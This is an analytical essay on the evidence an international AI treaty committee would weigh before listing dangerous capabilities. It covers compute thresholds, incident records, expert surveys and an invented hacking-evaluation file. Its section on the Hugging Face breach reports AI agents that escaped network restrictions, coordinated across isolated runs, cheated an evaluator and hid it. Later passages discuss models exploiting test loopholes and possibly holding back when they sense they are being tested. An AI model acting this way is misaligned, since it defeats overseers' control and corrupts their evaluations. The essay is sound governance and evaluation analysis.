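They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. They define superintelligence to include any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a model for that ability. The draft instead presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so no one has to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

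Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are cautious guesses. They set the ban threshold slightly below the compute used to train near-leading models in August 2025, because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous and wanted a margin for better algorithms. They set the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless. Evaluations have a supporting role, with the technical body testing models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether the limits need to change.

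The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by an executive council, where the United States and China would each have a veto. This is much faster than the 40 months it took to list chlorpyrifos, but partly because the council would be deciding on a number and would not have to agree that any particular ability was dangerous.

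### Why the number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (Barnett also co-wrote the draft agreement.) If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ after about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

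Developers can also build on a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, so ordinary fine-tuning of a very capable model would usually be legal. The limit would stop only much larger modifications, as Scher and colleagues intended.

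A model's ability also depends on how much computing it uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore this. In its example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when the model can make repeated attempts and reason at length. Those figures are illustrative, but a real effect of this kind appeared in AISI's hacking tests, where a larger token budget alone made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long.

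*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a 2025 paper, notes that companies don't necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use for training. It recommends that any measure of performance include the computing a model uses after release. But that computing depends on the model's users, so no single figure describes the model. It would also be harder to police than training. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but Ansari found none adequate against a capable state determined to evade it.

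Even a model's training compute depends on what is counted. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. However, Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks the total for GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included, so a treaty that counted experiments might have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

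The most serious weakness of compute as evidence is that it doesn't distinguish a model that is good at breaking into networks from one that is good at translation. It therefore proves almost nothing for a capability-class listing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The parties could put "training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP" on a schedule, but that would be a different kind of entry, which wouldn't require evidence of any particular ability.

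### The Hugging Face breach

Unlike compute, incidents can connect a listing to real danger. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to the summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

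The Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can carry an intrusion beyond a test environment, because the systems they attacked were not built for that purpose. AISI's simulations can only suggest this, since a sceptic can always object that the evaluators built the network and left out the defenders. During the breach, the agents also coordinated through an internal software tool that was not designed for communication between them, which evaluators might not have thought to test.

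But the parties can't work out a success rate from a single incident. Even with a full account of one breach, they wouldn't know how often similar agents would fail against other companies, or whether a criminal could afford to run so many agents.

People can also accept the same facts and disagree about the cause. The brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation. The panel is more worried that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. A delegate who opposed a listing could endorse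 the first explanation and recommend better security. A delegate who favoured one could reply that the agents still needed skill to exploit the security failures. The second argument is stronger for an entry on network intrusion, because the entry would concern that skill, whatever the agents' goals were.

The panel's brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

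### Whose record was it?

The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. This is better than relying on OpenAI alone, because Hugging Face was the victim and had its own systems to examine. But the agents ran at OpenAI, so anyone who wanted to see their messages and reasoning would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. The panel's review can't fill gaps in the underlying records.

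After the Salisbury attack, OPCW inspectors collected their own samples and kept them under seal. No international body has a comparable right to collect an AI company's logs. A treaty could require both the developer and the victim to keep their records after a serious incident and give copies to investigators, who could compare the two sets. Neither could then alter its records without risking a mismatch.

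Incident evidence also necessarily arrives late. The agents' activity began in May, OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and the panel published its brief on 21 September. Four months is quick for an international body, and the delay may have been tolerable in this case. But if a listing for engineered pathogens had to wait for an incident, that incident could be an epidemic.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. If serious incidents happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), which is 5% when λ is about 3. A year without incidents therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. If authorities learn of only half of all incidents, that limit rises to about six. Underreporting is a real possibility, since the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging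 pattern. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm, partly because they think the public may support controls only after something has gone wrong.

### Asking experts properly

Experts can give an opinion before any incident has happened and on questions that no test of a model can answer. In structured expert judgement, they all answer the same precise questions, usually with probabilities, and explain their reasons. In the Delphi method, they do this anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. In some methods, the organisers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

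The surveys cited in arguments about AI treaties are rarely this precise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people. This shows widespread concern in the field but is little help in deciding whether to list network intrusion. Wording can also greatly change the answers. In the same survey, researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

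A question for a listing should be narrower. Organisers might ask how many hospitals will lose patient records over the next two years if criminals can use a model with the listed ability, and how many if they can't. The difference between the answers would help with the last step of a proposer's argument, which is to show that a usable ability would lead to serious harm. The NCSC's Peter Haigh made a similar judgement when he called it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks. A structured exercise would collect many such judgements and show how much they differed.

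Experts tend to be overconfident, but organisers can check for this by asking questions whose answers are already known. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer, and only five do. A well-calibrated expert would get five or fewer right about 0.2% of the time. The check works best on questions close to the real one, but there are few past AI attacks with known outcomes to ask about.

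Agreement among experts can also be misleading if they all rely on the same system cards. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent experts. Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Adding another twenty would barely help, whereas adding a few from different fields or countries might.

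The choice of experts would be contentious, because many of the people who know most about leading models work for their developers or depend on them for access. WHO's drug experts must declare their interests, and members of an AI panel could do the same. Organisers should publish the full range of answers as well as an average. If half the experts put the risk at 2% and the other half at 40%, the average is 21%, an estimate none of them gave. The UN panel already has a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement, so it could reasonably run such an exercise without testing any models itself.

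### Combining them

The parties could use compute to choose which models to test first. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The number has probably grown, but it is still far smaller than the number of models people can download. The compute threshold should be low, because missing a dangerous model could be much worse than wasting some money on testing a harmless one.

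Some dangerous models would still fall below the threshold, so the parties would need other ways to select models. They could add any model that was derived from a larger one, did unusually well on a cheap screening test, or was involved in an incident. They could also test a random sample of the rest, although testing one in ten would give only a 10% chance of catching any particular model.

Evaluations would then establish whether a selected model had the ability. Low training compute wouldn't exempt a small model from listing if it succeeded in a sound test. If a large model failed, its size would be a reason to test it more thoroughly, but wouldn't prove that it was dangerous.

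A well-documented incident could show that an ability exists outside simulations. It would add less if the evaluation results and incident logs came from the same developer, since a gap in that developer's records could affect both. The parties should not make an incident a condition of listing. For biological weapons, they would have to rely on trials with safe substitutes and experts' estimates of the harm, and accept more doubt than for hacking.

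## What would an adequate evidence file contain?

The review committee will have to judge evaluations, incidents and expert estimates from a written file, however the proposing state combines them. No committee has ever received such a file, because there is no AI treaty. But researchers and evaluators have published standards for reporting AI tests, and these cover most of what the file would need.

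*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is among the most detailed reporting standards. It sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report their chemical and biological benchmarks, and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a stricter one. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a company could score well with a badly designed test if it disclosed enough for readers to see the problem. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to hacking. The case below does that, and borrows from other standards where STREAM has gaps.

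### An invented proposal

Suppose a state proposes listing autonomous intrusion into defended computer networks. Every name and figure here is made up. Controls would apply to all models trained with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer obtained an exemption. Three laboratories have tested two such models, Tern and Wren. Laboratory A is in the proposing state, B is in a neutral state, and C is in a state that opposes the listing. Wren's developer wants an exemption.

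The file starts with a claim that the committee can test. "Capable of sophisticated cyberattacks" would leave members arguing about what counts as sophisticated, so the proposing state writes this instead:

> An AI system has the listed ability if it can start with an ordinary user's login and gain administrative control of a network, without human help after its first instruction and at an average cost of less than $10,000 per success. The network must have up-to-date software and a security team that responds to alarms.

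OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a test might support: that a model can do something when testers try hard to bring it out, that one model outperforms another under the same conditions, or that a model's safeguards hold. The listing requires evidence only for the first claim. Each laboratory can therefore use the best harness it can build, whereas comparing models would require a shared harness.

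Under STREAM, developers should also state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the ability, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they made these decisions beforehand. In this case, the laboratories deposited their rules with the treaty's secretariat before the first run. The ability counts as shown if one model succeeds at least twice in each of two laboratories. If results differ widely, the laboratories will try one another's harnesses. The proposing state promised to withdraw the proposal if neither model succeeded in 60 runs.

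Next comes the threat. STREAM's minimum is a description of the attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI ability that would make it possible. Here the attacker is a criminal group with $50,000 and no expert hackers, which wants to lock hospitals out of their patient records and demand a ransom. The file sets out the steps and the evidence for each one:

- The group buys a stolen login. Police records show what these cost.
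- The model uses the login to take control of the network. The evaluations support this step.
- The hospital loses its records and turns patients away. Reports on past attacks show how often this happens and how long it lasts.
- More attacks succeed, in several countries, than would have without the model. A panel of experts has estimated how many.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating what kind of user a test represents, such as a typical customer or a malicious specialist. These tests represent a malicious amateur who has already bought a login, and the file has to state that they do not measure how hard it is to get that login.

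### Which model, which tasks and how much effort

STREAM requires a report to state the exact model version tested, whether it matches the one on sale, and which safeguards were on. Switching safeguards off doesn't always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two tests after its safety measures were in place than before, so both versions are worth testing. Tern's developer supplied a version with no safeguards, and the file records a digital fingerprint of its weights. Wren's developer switched off the filters around the model but left its safety training in place.

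Some of these entries, including the statement that the laboratories received the real Wren, depend on the developer's word, but an audit could check them. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduces the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to make such audits effective and universal. The institute defines an audit as verifying developers' claims about safety and security and assessing their systems and practices against standards. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), a research paper that accompanied the launch discusses "assurance levels" for this work, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The file should state which level an audit reached. This matters much more for Wren, since a developer could win an exemption by supplying a weakened model.

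The task description has to let the committee judge whether the test was fair. STREAM covers the number of tasks, the scoring, any checks on the answer key and an example task, with hazardous details blacked out if necessary. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* also requires evidence that a person or a leading model has completed at least one sample of the task. Without this evidence, a model may have failed only because the task was impossible. In the invented case, each laboratory built its own simulated network to a shared specification, and a professional hacker got through each network before the models tried.

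The evaluators also have to look for successes that a model didn't earn. The OpenAI playbook cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers discounted successes that exploited loopholes. Laboratory A struck out two of Tern's initial eleven successes because the model had found the target code in a backup that the evaluators forgot to delete. The file includes both logs.

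For elicitation, STREAM's stricter requirement covers the prompts and how evaluators designed them, the tools, the harness, any further training, and the limits on time and tokens. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) also calls for a record of settings evaluators tried and abandoned. It recommends developing prompts on 70% to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the reported result, because a harness tuned on the final tasks may work well only on those tasks. The document formally excludes tests of AI agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. In the invented case, each laboratory developed its harness on four practice networks and used a fifth for the reported runs.

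The record also shows that each laboratory spent about 30 working days getting the best performance out of Tern and about four on Wren.

### One laboratory disagrees

STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. The intervals here use the exact binomial method, as before.

| Laboratory | Tern's successes | 95% interval for Tern | Wren's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
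| A | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% | 0 of 20 |
| B | 7 of 20 | 15% to 59% | 0 of 20 |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% | 0 of 20 |
| C, using A's harness | 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% | 0 of 20 |

Disagreements like the one over Tern are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on AI benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

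Chance is a poor explanation for laboratory C's first result. If Tern had the same 40% success rate there as it had across A and B, all 20 attempts would fail in only about one of every 27,000 sets of 20. The logs showed two differences between C and the other laboratories. C's harness deleted the oldest part of Tern's record whenever it filled up, so Tern lost passwords it had already stolen. C had also hired people to defend its network, while A and B used AI defenders.

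Under the rules the laboratories had deposited, C then ran A's harness against its own human defenders, and Tern succeeded four times. This doesn't show how much of the gap the harness caused, since a model with a modest success rate can easily go from none in 20 to four in 20 by luck. But it does show that Tern can beat a human security team at least sometimes, and the logs come from a laboratory whose government would have preferred the opposite result.

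The human baseline helps the committee judge how much difference the model makes. STREAM calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited and motivated them, and what tools and time they had. People who don't try hard set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The laboratories hired six penetration testers, professionals whom companies pay to attack their own networks, and offered a bonus for success. Each had three weeks and cost $12,000. Four got in, so each success cost $18,000. At $200 a run, Tern cost $500 per success in laboratories A and B together, and $1,000 in C's second round. Six people are too few for a precise success rate, but the difference in cost is large enough to matter to the criminal group in the file, which could not afford many professionals.

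### Interests, secrets and dates

The file should disclose who paid for each test and who could influence the report. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and has published how it applies it. SecureBio discloses its funding and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Developers can read its reports in advance and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

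Developers can influence evaluators by means other than money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment may lose credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' notes or records. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators risk losing access and facing legal threats, so the file should also state whether the developer could have punished an evaluator for a bad report. In the invented case, Wren's developer paid laboratory B's computing costs and had the right to inspect its notes. Even if laboratory B acted properly, the committee has less reason to rely on its failure to break in using Wren.

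Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave them out if an independent third party, such as a government institute, has seen them and vouches for them in the report. Delegates from a rival state may not trust that third party, so a treaty file would need a confidential annex that the committee's own experts could read. AISI reports that evaluators from the international network still see open questions about what to share and how flexible a report template should be. A treaty would have to settle both questions before the first proposal.

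Finally, each finding needs a date and, where appropriate, an expiry date. STREAM also calls for a forecast of how much better tools might improve the model over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download it. The findings on Wren's failures expire after six months, while those on Tern's successes have no expiry date.

### May the capability class be listed?

The committee first checks whether the laboratories tested what the entry describes. The member from laboratory C's country objects that AI defenders are not a "security team", which would leave only C's second round as valid evidence. Four successes in that round would still satisfy the entry, but the deposited rule requires successes in two laboratories. The committee could ask B to repeat its test against people. Instead, it recommends the wording "human or automated defenders", which matches what the laboratories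 tested, and records the objection that it changed the text after seeing the results.

The cost limit is less of a problem, because even at the lower end of the interval for C's second round, a success would cost about $3,500, well below the $10,000 limit.

Another member complains that laboratory C got its four successes only after borrowing a harness that worked elsewhere. This would be a serious fault in a comparison of two models, but the listing needs only proof that a model has the ability. The logs rule out the obvious shortcuts, and the laboratories had agreed to exchange harnesses before they had any results.

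The remaining question is how much harm the attacks would cause. The tests used simulated networks with no patients or staff, and two committee members think the expert panel overestimated the number of hospitals that would lose their records. Following STREAM's criterion for reporting such disagreements, the committee prints their reasons beside the estimate. Even on the panel's lowest figure, attacks would disrupt dozens of hospitals a year in several countries. The committee recommends the listing, though members who weigh the harm differently could reasonably have voted against it while accepting all the test results.

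### May Wren be exempted?

The laboratories disagreed about Tern but agreed about Wren, which failed all 80 of its runs. Wren's developer argues that if the committee can recommend a listing when laboratories disagree, it can surely grant an exemption when they agree.

The 80 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Twenty came from the harness that had hidden Tern's ability. In 12 of the other 60, Wren refused to continue partway through, which may reflect its safety training more than its skill. The remaining 48 show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is below about 6%. At $200 a run, a 6% rate would mean one success for about $3,300, which is under the entry's $10,000 limit, so Wren could meet the definition and still produce these results. The limit corresponds to a 2% success rate, and ruling that out at the same confidence would take 149 straight failures. The 101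 additional runs would cost about $20,000, which the developer could easily pay.

The file has other weaknesses that more runs would not fix. The laboratories put far less work into Wren than into Tern, and mostly adapted harnesses they had built for Tern. They did not train Wren further on examples of successful attacks, and someone who stole its weights could remove the safety training that made it refuse. Wren reached the last stage before full control in seven of the 48 runs, so a modestly better harness might be enough for it to gain full control. Results like Wren's can also mislead, since Tern failed 20 times in a row at laboratory C but turned out to have the ability.

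In 31 of the 48 runs, Wren's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. This doesn't prove that Wren held back. The OpenAI playbook describes an experiment in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, although its reasoning showed clear signs of awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. Wren failed, so the committee doesn't have correct answers as evidence that it didn't hold back.

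The committee refuses the exemption for now. The controls apply only because the developer has not shown that Wren can't break into defended networks, and the committee does not conclude that it can. Before it reconsiders, the committee asks for a version of Wren without safety training, as much effort on Wren as the laboratories put into Tern, further training on successful attacks, at least 149 runs without refusals, and a replacement for laboratory B that takes no money from the developer.

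The developer could fairly reply that few small companies can afford all this. The committee could accept a cheaper set of tests for a model that can't get past the first machine, but Wren is too close to succeeding for that.

### What public reports supply

Public model reports would fill only part of this file. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in its summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. Individual tests were documented less completely than this combined count suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4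 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

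All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own standard. They did invite each company to dispute its scores. They also chose companies that were already unusually open, and all three reports date from spring 2025. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed. The 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues covers far more models, though mostly on ordinary benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

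The last column below draws on these two studies where they cover the item. The other entries are judgements based on the model reports and system cards discussed so far.

| Item in the file | Failure it guards against | Do public model reports usually supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | Arguments over what the entry means, or a standard that moves after the results | Partly: many give a threshold, but none of the three 2025 reports stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion |
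| Threat and causal chain | A sound score for a skill that leads to no serious harm | Partly: they usually describe the threat but seldom give evidence for every step |
| Model identity | A result for a version that nobody uses, or one that the developer weakened | Partly: outsiders can rarely check it |
| Task description | Impossible, leaked or badly graded tasks | Partly: none of the three 2025 reports included an example question |
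| Elicitation record | Mistaking a weak test for a weak model | Rarely in full: none of the three did |
| Runs and uncertainty | Mistaking luck for ability, or too few failures for safety | Sometimes: only Gemini's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Human baseline | A score that readers can't interpret | Sometimes: the o3 and Opus 4 reports gave one for the virology test, and Gemini's did not |
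| Replication | One laboratory's mistake or bias | Rarely: most published results have a single source |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators who depend on the developer's goodwill | Rarely: evaluators' own reports are a better source |
| Date and expiry | An old failure that a developer cites as current proof of safety | A date, but almost never an expiry date |
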